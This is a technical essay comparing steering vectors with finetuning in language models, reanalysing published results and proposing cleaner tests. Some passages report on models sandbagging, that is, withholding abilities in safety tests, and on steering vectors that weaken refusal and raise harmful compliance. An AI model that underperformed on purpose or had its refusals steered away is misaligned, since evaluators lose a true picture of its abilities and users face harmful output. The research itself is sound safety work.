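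The place where LoFiT intervenes seems unlikely to account for a loss of 38 points, even though it is before the MLP. In Llama-3.1-8B, the offsets for all heads in a layer contain 4,096 numbers, and the layer's output matrix $W_O$ turns them into a constant vector that is added to the residual stream. This matrix is square, so if it is invertible, the offsets can produce any constant shift. The shift also reaches the block's output directly, because the residual stream bypasses the MLP. A vector added after one block enters the next block before attention, whereas LoFiT's shift enters after attention. This half-layer difference accounted for a loss of only 1.2 points on Qwen3-4B.

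Failed training is the more likely explanation. With 1,770 test questions, 48.7% is indistinguishable from guessing. The appendix lists the learning rates tried for several other methods but none for LoFiT or JoLA. Because $W_O$ rescales every update to the offsets, a learning rate that suits vectors in the residual stream may not suit heads. Lai and colleagues report 56.1% for LoFiT and 58.3% for JoLA on Winogrande, using the instruction-tuned version of the model and only 200 training examples, while Adila and colleagues had about 9,250. The setups differ in other ways, but a method that works would not normally do worse with over forty times as much data.

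A direct test would start from the vectors that scored 86.6%. For each vector $\delta$, the researcher solves $W_O v = \delta$ for the offsets $v$ that produce the same shift, and inserts them in the next layer's heads. If the score stays near 86%, possibly after a little more training, then the heads were an adequate place to intervene and LoFiT's training failed. If the score stays near 50% even after careful training, then intervening in the heads explains the shortfall.

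### Errors in the published table

The published differences from full finetuning need checking. For LoFiT and JoLA on this task, they are −39.1 and −37.5 points, which imply a finetuned score of 87.8. The paper's main table gives 86.4, so the differences should be −37.7 and −36.1. The difference for the single vectors on ListOps is listed as −2.8 but should be −0.8. For LoFiT on ARC-Challenge with Llama-3.2-1B, the table lists a difference of −20.0, but the scores give −14.0.

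These corrections reduce the average shortfall on Llama-3.1-8B from 9.2 to 8.9 points for LoFiT and from 1.7 to 1.4 for the single vectors. The diagnosis uses the scores themselves, so it does not change. On Llama-3.2-1B, the reported standard deviations for LoFiT and JoLA are identical to those for LoRA and ReFT on all four listed tasks, which suggests a copying mistake.

A bigger concern is that the average gap to full finetuning is weak evidence of a general problem with larger models. Adila and colleagues say that LoFiT and JoLA become unstable on these models, where their average gap is about 9 points, but Winogrande accounts for about 70% of LoFiT's total shortfall on the largest model. On the other five tasks, the average gap is 3.2 points for LoFiT and 1.7 for the single vectors.

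### Disagreement about the best place

Lai and colleagues, by contrast, found that changing attention heads had more effect than changing bias terms, MLP layers or hidden states. Changing several kinds of component at once often made results worse. On eight commonsense tasks with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, their method, JoLA, averaged 70.6%, compared with 66.6% for LoRA, 66.0% for ReFT and 56.2% for LoFiT.

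These averages depend on more than where each method intervenes. JoLA and LoFiT both act on attention heads but differ by 14 points, so how a method chooses and trains its changes matters a great deal. Lai and colleagues also scored each baseline by its average over five settings rather than its best. This penalizes methods that are sensitive to their settings, even if a normal search would have found a good one. The small training set may also matter, because JoLA's gates remove changes that a few hundred examples can't support.

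A cleaner test changes only where the vector is applied and keeps the type of vector, the data and the tuning budget fixed. The *AxBench* scores for ReFT-r1 at two layers come close, but the concepts differed between the layers. The search should also cover different points within a layer, since most searches compare only layers.

### Too few places

An intervention can also fall short because it acts at too few layers or token positions. Adila and colleagues applied ReFT at every layer but only to some tokens in the prompt, either the last token or the first and last seven. Their own interventions are part of each block and so act on every token.

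This may explain much of ReFT's large shortfall on ListOps, where the prompts contain long nested expressions. On Llama-3.2-1B, ReFT scored 49.3%, while one constant vector per layer scored 64.6% with less than a tenth of the parameters. On Gemma-3-1B, the scores were 50.3% and 61.9%. A constant vector is a simpler change than ReFT's trained function, but acting on more tokens probably made up for that. On Qwen3-4B, however, ReFT led by 3.4 points. Running ReFT on all tokens, with nothing else changed, would test this explanation.

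The instruction-tuning experiment gives similar but weaker evidence about layers. ReFT won 9.50% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo when it acted on four layers at rank 4, and 10.96% when it acted on all layers at rank 16. The difference is about 2.2 standard errors, but the rank and the number of layers changed together. Running ReFT on all layers at rank 4 would separate their effects.

How many places an intervention needs to act on depends on the behaviour. An image model works in repeated steps and keeps separate activations for text and image tokens. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, a reduced set of vectors acted only on text tokens, in early steps and in the passes that use the prompt. It recovered 89.5% of the gain for rendering text, about five points less than the full set, which has eight times as many parameters. For preferred images, it recovered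 73.7%, 17 points less than the full set.

### Shifts that vary with the input

A constant vector will fall short if the behaviour requires different shifts for different tokens. The best constant approximation to a set of required shifts $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_N$ is their average $\bar\delta$, and the share of their total squared length that it captures is

$$\frac{\|\bar\delta\|^2}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|\delta_i\|^2}.$$

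If two tokens need the shifts $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$, the average is $(3, 0)$ and the share is 9/10. If they need $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$, the average is $(1, 0)$ and the share is only 1/10. A researcher with a finetuned model can calculate the share from the oracle before training anything else. A low share suggests that a constant vector may fail but doesn't prove it, because a constant vector can sometimes produce the right outputs without copying the activations, as it did in the image models.

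Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, separate this error from the error of the small-change approximation. They scale a LoRA weight change by a number $s$ and follow how the activation $h'$ changes with $s$ for an input $x$:

$$h'(x, s) \approx h(x) + s\,\frac{\partial h'}{\partial s}(x, 0).$$

The derivative is a steering vector for that input, and averaging it over many inputs gives one constant vector for all inputs. Kunda and colleagues show that the error from using the derivative is bounded by how sharply the activation curves as $s$ grows, and the error from averaging is bounded by how much the derivative varies between inputs.

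Their analysis suggests comparing how well the constant vector imitates a half-strength and a full-strength weight change. The curvature error grows roughly with $s^2$, while the averaging error and the intended shift both grow with $s$. If the error relative to the intended shift is much smaller at half strength, curvature is the main problem. If it hardly changes, the cause is probably input dependence.

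The usual intermediate reference is an adapter at the same places. Adila and colleagues provide a series of these on GSM8K:

| Model | One vector per layer | Rank-1 adapter | Rank-8 adapter | Full finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 28.6 | 29.2 | 31.5 | 32.2 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 18.0 | 19.0 | 21.6 | 23.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.1 | 39.1 | 37.4 | 37.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.7 | 40.7 | 43.4 | 44.0 |

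A rank-1 adapter adds one fixed direction whose strength depends on the token. On the three models where the constant vectors fell short, it helped by only about a point. The rank-8 adapter, which can also vary the direction, closed at least two thirds of the gap on each of these models. We would expect this if mathematics requires different shifts for different tokens. But the rank-8 adapter also has roughly ten times as many parameters as the vectors, so its size may explain part of the gain.

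A poorly trained intervention can look as if it needs to depend on the input. On BoolQ, Gemma-3-1B scored 74.2% with constant vectors and 83.1% with the rank-1 adapter, nearly the same as full finetuning's 83.3%. The gap between the vectors and the adapter seems to show a need for input dependence, but better training alone might have closed part of it, because the best learning rate for the vectors was at the edge of the range searched.

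The image study avoids unequal size by training a LoRA with as many parameters as the vectors, on the same data and for the same number of updates. Among models improved by reinforcement learning, the study detected no difference between the LoRA and the vectors for three of the four base models. For the fourth, the video model Wan2.1, the LoRA recovered only 69.7% of the gain, while the vectors recovered 111.9%. The vectors' lack of input dependence therefore did not limit them in these models.

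### When the model lacks the knowledge

A model may fail to show a behaviour because it has never learned what the behaviour requires. A test of prior knowledge should give the unmodified model every reasonable chance, with clear prompts, worked examples and several attempts. Even one success in twenty may show that the model has some of the knowledge.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, argue that steering works for traits and fails for knowledge. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours with vectors computed at layer 15. A judge model scored from 0 to 100 how strongly each response showed the behaviour:

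| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering cannot inject knowledge that is not already active in the context. But the prompted model scored 89.1 on public figures after being told little more than whom to imitate. If the steered model is the same one, its weights already contained the knowledge, and the steering vector failed to bring it out. The text indicates that the models are the same, although one figure caption names Llama-2-70B as the prompted model. Another caveat is that the judge scored how well the model played Marie Curie, not whether its statements about her were true.

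Several other causes could explain the low score. All the vectors came from one layer, and Bas and Novak acknowledge that other layers might suit other behaviours. The strength was often too high. Steered responses averaged 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, while prompted ones scored around 80 and 88. When Bas and Novak varied the strength, personas reached some of the highest peak scores and personality traits peaked lower, reversing their order in the table. A constant vector may also be too simple for imitating a person, since a question about radium and one about childhood draw on different facts. Bas and Novak list finetuning as one of their three methods but report no scores for it, so the size of the shortfall against a finetuned model is unknown. A trained vector and an input-dependent adapter are the natural next tests.

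The image study comes closer to testing missing knowledge. On 146 prompts that the original model usually gets wrong, the model still succeeded 14.9% of the time with another random seed, and the vectors recovered 97.7% of the gain from reinforcement learning. The study also covers models finetuned on example pictures to draw a new subject, including six fictional people whom the original model could not have known. For these models, the vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the improvement in likeness, and a LoRA of the same size recovered more. These finetuned references were themselves LoRAs, not fully finetuned models.

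The vectors did worse when the model had to learn something new, but they still recovered most of the gain, so a trained vector can evidently store some new information. The same-size LoRA did better, which suggests that new content also requires shifts that vary with the input. If so, the two causes overlap.

The two parts of the study differ in training method as well as in the novelty of the content. Reinforcement learning produced one set of references, and imitation of examples produced the other. Venhoff and colleagues' reasoning vectors likewise recovered far more of the gap to models trained by reinforcement learning than to models trained by imitation. To isolate the effect of missing knowledge, one could use the same supervised training for two matched sets of facts, one that the model already knows but does not mention by default and one invented for the test. If a trained vector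 matches finetuning on the known facts and falls short only on the invented ones, missing knowledge is the likely cause.

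## What a match with finetuning shows

A vector may fall short of full finetuning because the model lacks the relevant knowledge. When a vector matches full finetuning, many researchers conclude that the model already had the ability. They argue that a fixed vector can only amplify what the model already computes, so full finetuning can't have added anything new either.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) describes the first premise, that steering works by "strengthening existing computations rather than introducing new mechanisms", as a widespread view. If the argument holds, safety tests of the unmodified model can miss abilities that a few thousand numbers would bring out. In August 2026, Le, Tan and Williams-King reported in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* that changes to activations can match finetuning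 at bringing out abilities that models withhold in tests. This narrows an earlier conclusion that finetuning brings out such abilities and steering does not.

### What a vector can carry

The first premise is nearly true for a vector added after the last layer, where only the conversion into token probabilities remains. If $u_t$ is the row of the output matrix for token $t$, then (leaving out the final rescaling) a vector $s$ changes the token's probability from $p(t)$ to

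$$p'(t) = \frac{p(t)\,e^{u_t \cdot s}}{\sum_x p(x)\,e^{u_x \cdot s}}.$$

The factor $e^{u_t \cdot s}$ is the same for every prompt, so the vector $s$ can make "therefore" more likely everywhere, but it can't favour "42" in one problem and "17" in another.

The premise is weaker for earlier layers. Later layers process the shifted activations nonlinearly, so the same vector can have different effects on different problems. Training can also put information into the vector that the model didn't have. Suppose a researcher trains a vector until the model recites a newly invented eight-digit code. The model could already write digits, but the code, about 27 bits of information, came from the training. Real examples include the 2022 vectors that made a model produce a given sentence and the image-model vectors that recovered much of the likeness of fictional people.

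One vector for Qwen2.5-Math-7B has 3,584 trained parameters. Schulman and his colleagues used an estimate of about two bits per trained parameter for LoRA. At that rate, the vector could store roughly 7,000 bits, or 900 bytes, and a vector at each of the model's 28 layers would bring the total to about 25 kilobytes. That is far too little for a mathematics course, but plenty for a habit such as working in steps. The two-bit estimate comes from other kinds of training, so it may not hold for vectors.

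The source of the training signal also matters. Vakada, Li and Ji (2026), in *Label-Free Steering*, trained vectors without giving the model any correct answers. The model answered each problem several times, and reinforcement learning rewarded the answers that agreed with the majority. These are the results on the 500 problems of MATH-500, in percent correct:

| Model | Unmodified | Majority vote of the unmodified model | Trained vectors | Full finetuning |
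|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.9 | 73.4 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 56.0 | 65.5 | 79.5 | 83.8 |

The vectors recovered 99% of the finetuning gain on the first model and 85% on the second. Training used the same 500 problems as the test, but the vectors also raised accuracy on 4,500 other MATH problems, from 46.3% to 70.9% for the first model and from 52.5% to 75.4% for the second.

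For Qwen2.5-7B, this is good evidence of a latent ability. A majority vote already gave the right answer to most of the problems that the vectors helped with, so the vectors mainly made a single answer as reliable as a vote. The second model scored 14 points higher than its original majority vote, probably in part because the votes improved during training. Training used no correct answers from outside, but that doesn't show the ability was there at the start, since a student may also learn to do something new by working through exercises without the solutions.

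Vakada and colleagues also give a reason why so few numbers can be enough, and it doesn't depend on the ability being old. Training follows the gradient $g$ of the expected reward. A vector can use only the part of $g$ that lies in the directions open to it, written $P_S g$. For a small enough step size $\eta$, one step raises the expected reward by at least

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\,\|P_S g\|^2.$$

Across nine vectors of equal size at different layers, the squared length had a rank correlation of 0.92 with how well training later worked. A vector can therefore come close to full finetuning when it can capture enough of the useful gradient. That gradient may bring out an existing ability or build a new one.

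### One vector at one layer

The second premise, that the vector matches finetuning, needs the same scrutiny. Sinii had worked on a 2025 comparison between vectors at every layer and full reinforcement learning. For *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii's team trained a single vector at one layer in each run to see what each layer could contribute. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, and tested on six benchmarks: two years of the AIME competition, AMC23, MATH500, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench.

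The table gives the mean accuracy over the six, with greedy decoding and with answers sampled from the model's unaltered probabilities, as in training.

| | Qwen, sampled | Qwen, greedy | Llama, sampled | Llama, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 14.3 | 24.8 | 11.7 | 21.5 |
| Vector at the last layer | 29.4 | 38.7 | 14.7 | 21.6 |
| Vector at the layer before | 36.9 | 39.6 | 20.1 | 23.1 |
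| Best single vector | 40.1 | 43.9 | 24.7 | 26.6 |
| Vectors at all layers | 42.9 | 42.6 | 25.8 | – |
| Full finetuning | 43.8 | 46.0 | 26.4 | 28.4 |
| Gap recovered by the last-layer vector | 51% | 66% | 20% | 1% |

The last row is calculated from the published scores. The paper's greedy scores for Llama with vectors at all layers are identical to the sampled ones, which must be a copying mistake, so the table omits them. The best single vector's score is also slightly inflated, because choosing the best layer by test score favours layers that scored well by chance.

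The paper says that Qwen's last-layer vector closes over half of the gap to full training. The reference is unclear because the main plot's caption mentions full finetuning, while the text describes the plotted comparison as steering at all layers. The difference is small with sampled answers, where the vector recovers 51% of the gap to full finetuning and 53% of the gap to all-layer steering. With greedy answers, the figures are 66% and 78%. The paper's claim that several single-layer vectors match under greedy decoding refers to a match with all-layer steering, and none of them reaches full finetuning's 46.0.

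Greedy decoding raises the unmodified Qwen model's score by 10.5 points, more than a third of what full finetuning adds when answers are sampled. For Llama, it provides two thirds of the finetuning gain. Finetuning therefore partly taught the models to put more probability on tokens they already ranked first. Llama's last-layer vector adds 3.0 points with sampling but 0.1 with greedy decoding, so it probably helped only by reducing unlucky draws.

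The all-layer vectors recover 97% of Qwen's gap with sampling and 84% with greedy decoding. Full finetuning leads by 3.4 points with greedy decoding, but about 84% of that lead comes from the equivalent of six problems on AIME and AMC23, which together have only 100 problems. On the three larger benchmarks, the lead is 1.0 to 1.2 points. For Qwen, it is therefore reasonable to assume that the vectors match full finetuning, although the match is not exact.

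### A gain from one word

The last-layer vector can only favour some tokens over others, because no later layers process it. Sinii and colleagues compared Qwen's vector with the output direction of every token, and "To" was the closest match. On 1,000 prompts, the vector also raised the probability of "To" more than that of any other token, mostly at the very start of the answer.

They then removed the vector, appended "To" to each prompt, and had the unmodified model continue from there. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points with both decoding methods, about three quarters of the vector's gain. Adding that one word closes roughly a third of the gap to full finetuning with sampled answers and half of it with greedy ones.

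This is much stronger evidence for a latent ability than the match between the vectors and finetuning. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 150,000 takes at most about 17 bits, too few to encode a method for solving equations. It is less clear which ability the word brings out. Starting with "To" may lead the model to reason in steps, or it may mainly lead it to write answers that the automatic checker can read.

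The effect is weaker in Llama. Its last-layer vector doesn't closely resemble any single token, though it favours "Step" and "final". The largest increase is for "Step" as the first token. Appending "Step" helped, and with greedy decoding it helped more than the vector. A vector acts on every token, so it continues to disturb the answer after a good start.

The vector one layer earlier selects an opening, and in Qwen it also favours words for the process of solving, such as "calculations" in place of "solution", and tokens that begin a new line or a comment in Python code. Most of its effect passes through the last layer's MLP. When Sinii and colleagues let the vector bypass that layer's attention, it kept over half of its gain in Qwen and about 70% in Llama.

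Opening words and formatting therefore explain much of the gain near the end of the model, but not the performance of the best single vectors, which sit in earlier layers and score about ten points higher than Qwen's last-layer vector when answers are sampled. Sinii and colleagues do not establish what those vectors do.

They also moved sets of vectors between related models. Vectors trained on Qwen2.5-1.5B gave its instruction-tuned version 94% of the gain it got from its own vectors. Moving vectors in the other direction gave 38%, and vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse. Successful transfer suggests that related models use similar directions. It doesn't show that the ability existed before the vector was trained, because a vector that added new information could also transfer.

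### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base

Venhoff and colleagues make the most developed case that finetuning teaches a model when to use its abilities. Their main evidence is that their rebuilt models recovered 76% of the gap for reinforcement learning but only 11% for imitation. In October 2025 they had concluded that thinking models in general use abilities already present in their base models, but the 2026 version limits this conclusion mainly to reinforcement learning.

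A small sparse autoencoder uses the thinking model's activations to sort its sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step, and another language model names each kind. Gradient descent then trains one vector per kind so that the base model, when run on the thinking model's answers, predicts the thinking model's next token wherever the two disagree.

When the rebuilt model writes an answer, the base model and the thinking model both predict each token. If they agree, that token is kept. If they disagree, the autoencoder picks a category from the thinking model's activations, the matching vector steers the base model toward it, and the base model chooses the token. For the models trained by reinforcement learning, this happened at about 5% to 12% of tokens.

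Venhoff and colleagues tested each part of the system by replacing it with something random. The figures are the average gap recovered on GSM8K and MATH500:

| Version | 1.5B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | about 77% | about 77% |
| Random category | 20–28% | 20–28% |
| Random positions | −8% | 28% |
| Random directions | −28% | −13% |

These results rule out the explanation that any intervention at any position would help. The thinking model may still contribute knowledge of mathematics as well as timing. If the base model is about to write a wrong number and the thinking model would write a different one, their disagreement marks the error. The poor results for random positions fit this explanation as well as they fit the paper's.

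Venhoff and colleagues reply that so few interventions, with so few vectors, can't contain enough information to produce correct answers. But 60 choices among 15 categories can carry up to $60 \times \log_2 15 \approx 234$ bits, and a three-digit answer needs only about 10. This upper bound doesn't show that answers leak through, and the system wasn't built to pass them on, but the sparsity of the steering alone can't rule this out. A better test would be to train a small classifier on the base model's own activations to decide when to steer, and then steer without the thinking model. If recovery stayed high, the timing would be simple enough to get from the base model alone.

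The contrast between the two kinds of training is also less clear than it appears from the averages. Venhoff and colleagues argue that the vectors must explain the contrast, because both kinds of thinking model perform about equally well at similar sizes. This is true at 32 billion parameters, where the MATH500 scores are 95.8 and 97.5, but not at 1.5 billion, where they are 58.6 and 93.4 and the base models also differ. The fairest comparison is the 32B pair, which shares the base model Qwen2.5-32B. For that pair, the system recovered 60% of the MATH500 gap for the model trained with reinforcement learning and 15% for the one trained by imitation, which is still a large difference.

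The low figure could mean that imitation taught new ways of reasoning or, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge, that the vectors were poorly trained. Even for reinforcement learning, the 32B system recovered only about half of the gap on the held-out MATH problems, so that training may also have taught something new.

### Equal scores and equal mechanisms

Even if both premises hold and the scores are equal, the steered and finetuned models may succeed on different problems. If both have accuracy $a$ above one half, the share of problems that both get right or both get wrong can be anywhere from $2a - 1$ to 1. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both models score 87.22% on GSM8K. If that score is based on one answer per problem, one model could be right and the other wrong on about a quarter of the problems.

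Comparing answers item by item takes almost no extra work after the test. The baseline should be a second finetuning run with a new seed, since two finetuned models also differ from each other. If those two agree on 90% of problems, a steered model that agrees with each of them on 89% gives no reason to suspect a different mechanism, but one that agrees on only 80% does. Shared errors are especially informative because there are many ways to be wrong, so two models that often give the same wrong answer probably reason in similar ways.

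Supporting a claim about mechanism also requires comparing activations. One can measure the shift each method causes at several layers on the same prompts, as with the oracle, and check whether the shifts point the same way. Sinii and colleagues did this for vectors trained at different layers of Qwen. At the end of the model, the shifts from all layers except the last were similar to one another, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 (1 means the same direction). The last-layer vector's shift was much less similar, at about 0.21.

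Vectors trained at many different layers gave similar scores, but they seem to have done so through different internal changes. As the shift from an early vector passed through the model, it became nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained at later layers, so the early vector did not work by reproducing the shift that a later vector adds directly. If vectors trained on the same data with the same reward can differ this much, so can a vector and a fully finetuned model.

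A third comparison uses inputs unlike the training data, where two mechanisms that produce the same test results may produce different ones. Another easy check is to apply the vector to the finetuned model. If the score has room to rise but the vector doesn't raise it, the vector and finetuning may rely on the same change. In Turner's sycophancy experiment, the vector still had a large effect after finetuning, which suggests that the two changes were at least partly different.

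### Adding the differences back

A more direct test is to steer the original model with the average activation difference and see how much of the finetuned behaviour appears. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* does this for models finetuned on insecure code. The finetuning had made most of them more willing to answer harmful requests. The paper averages the difference over 6,000 coding prompts and applies the resulting vectors at a few layers, at three times their natural size, while the model processes the prompt and generates the first few tokens.

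The table gives the share of coherent harmful answers on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests. The last two columns give those answers' scores, from 0 to 100, for unrequested code.

| Model | Original | Finetuned | Steered | Code, finetuned | Code, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.00% | 19.81% | 23.32% | 40.32 | 11.44 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.32% | 13.42% | 19.81% | 40.48 | 2.18 |
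| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.00% | 11.50% | 18.21% | 44.44 | 6.60 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.60% | 21.73% | 57.51% | 5.88 | 4.22 |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.88% | 1.92% | 11.18% | 33.33 | 10.03 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2.24% | 0.64% | 20.45% | 50.00 | 7.98 |

By the usual score, the steered model recovers 118% of the behavioural gap on Qwen3.5-27B and 278% on Qwen2.5-32B. But the steered models still behave differently from the finetuned ones. Their answers contain much less stray code in most cases, and they comply with some requests that the finetuned model refuses. On Gemma and Llama, finetuning did not increase harmful answers on this test, although steering with vectors taken from the finetuned models did.

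At strength 1, each vector equals the average shift that finetuning caused at its layer, and this reproduces hardly any of the behaviour. Only one of the 313 answers from Qwen3.5-27B was coherent and harmful, compared with 62 from the finetuned model. This may be because the finetuned model depends on shifts that vary with the request or continue through the whole answer. The share of coherent, harmful answers rose to 37.38% at strength 2.5, then fell to zero at strength 5 because nearly all the answers were incoherent. The finetuned models here were LoRAs, so the results may differ for full finetuning.

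Every test request was harmful, so the vectors may mainly weaken refusal. Earlier work found that even random vectors can do this. Vectors from models finetuned on secure code had no comparable effect, which counts against that explanation, but a comparison with random vectors of the same length would test it more directly.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) reports a related experiment on 33 narrowly finetuned models. Some had learned false facts from invented documents, and others had learned to give bad advice, play a word game or express a love of cats. Minder and colleagues averaged the activation differences between the finetuned and original models over the first five tokens of unrelated web text and added them to the finetuned model, not the original. The output then resembled the finetuning data. When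 asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the cat model began to write about "cozy cat coffee".

A language model acting as an investigator identified the broad aim of the finetuning in 91% of cases when it had these results and could send five prompts to the models. Without the results, it did so in only 39% of cases, even with fifty prompts. The differences therefore contain information about the training. However, the experiment doesn't show how much of the behaviour a vector would restore in the original model, because it strengthens a behaviour that is already present and measures how closely the text resembles the training data.

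Minder and colleagues also tested whether the finetuned model uses this constant shift. For an average difference $\bar\delta$, they replaced only the part of the finetuned activation that lies along $\bar\delta$ with the original model's:

$$\tilde h = P h_{\text{base}} + (I - P) h_{\text{FT}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^\top}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}.$$

This made all three models they tested worse at predicting the finetuning data, and two of them better at predicting ordinary text. The constant shift is therefore part of what the models learned in finetuning, and Minder and colleagues suspect it is a form of overfitting. When every training example is about cake, a model can lower its loss by making cake-related text more likely in every context.

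Results from mixing ordinary text into the training data support this. Adding one ordinary document for every ten training documents weakened the traces considerably, and when two were added for every one, steering had little effect. Some models trained on the mixed data learned the false facts less well, which may explain part of the weakening. Ordinary chat finetuning, which covers many topics, left few or no traces. So if a constant vector matches a narrowly finetuned model, the match may be due to the uniform training data and may not carry over to finetuning on varied material.

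### Where a change works and where a behaviour is stored

If a vector at layer 15 or an edit to one MLP matches finetuning, that alone doesn't show that the behaviour is stored there. Many studies have checked such claims about location by changing the suspected component and seeing whether the behaviour changes. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) calls this a reasonable step that has led to misleading interpretations. On its own, a successful edit doesn't show that this component has to change, that it is the best one to change, or that edits work better where the evidence for storage is stronger.

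A change to the residual stream can override information from elsewhere in the model. Adding a vector after the last layer could make a model answer "medicine" to the question about Pierre Curie, although nobody would say that the last layer stores his profession. ROME's successful edits to middle layers are therefore limited evidence of where GPT stores facts.

In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, single-layer vectors at 25 of the 28 layers each raised the sampled score from 14.3 to at least 35. A vector's success at a layer does not show that the layer stores the mathematical skill, because the model would then have to store the same skill in 25 places.

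A failure to match finetuning can also mislead. Vectors at layers 23 and 24 reached only about 21, far below vectors at neighbouring layers. Sinii and colleagues traced the problem to the rescaling step at the start of layer 25, which limited the vectors' effect. A vector inserted just after that step did about as well as one at layer 25.

Evidence that a component stores a behaviour requires the reverse test, in which researchers remove or scramble the component. If the behaviour survives, the model didn't need that component. If the behaviour disappears while similar behaviours remain, the component at least plays a specific part, though it may only pass on information stored elsewhere. To find where finetuning put a behaviour, researchers can copy the finetuned weights of one layer at a time into the original model, then restore the original weights of one layer at a time in the finetuned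 model. A layer that adds the behaviour in the first test and removes it in the second is a much better candidate for where the behaviour is stored than a layer where a vector works.
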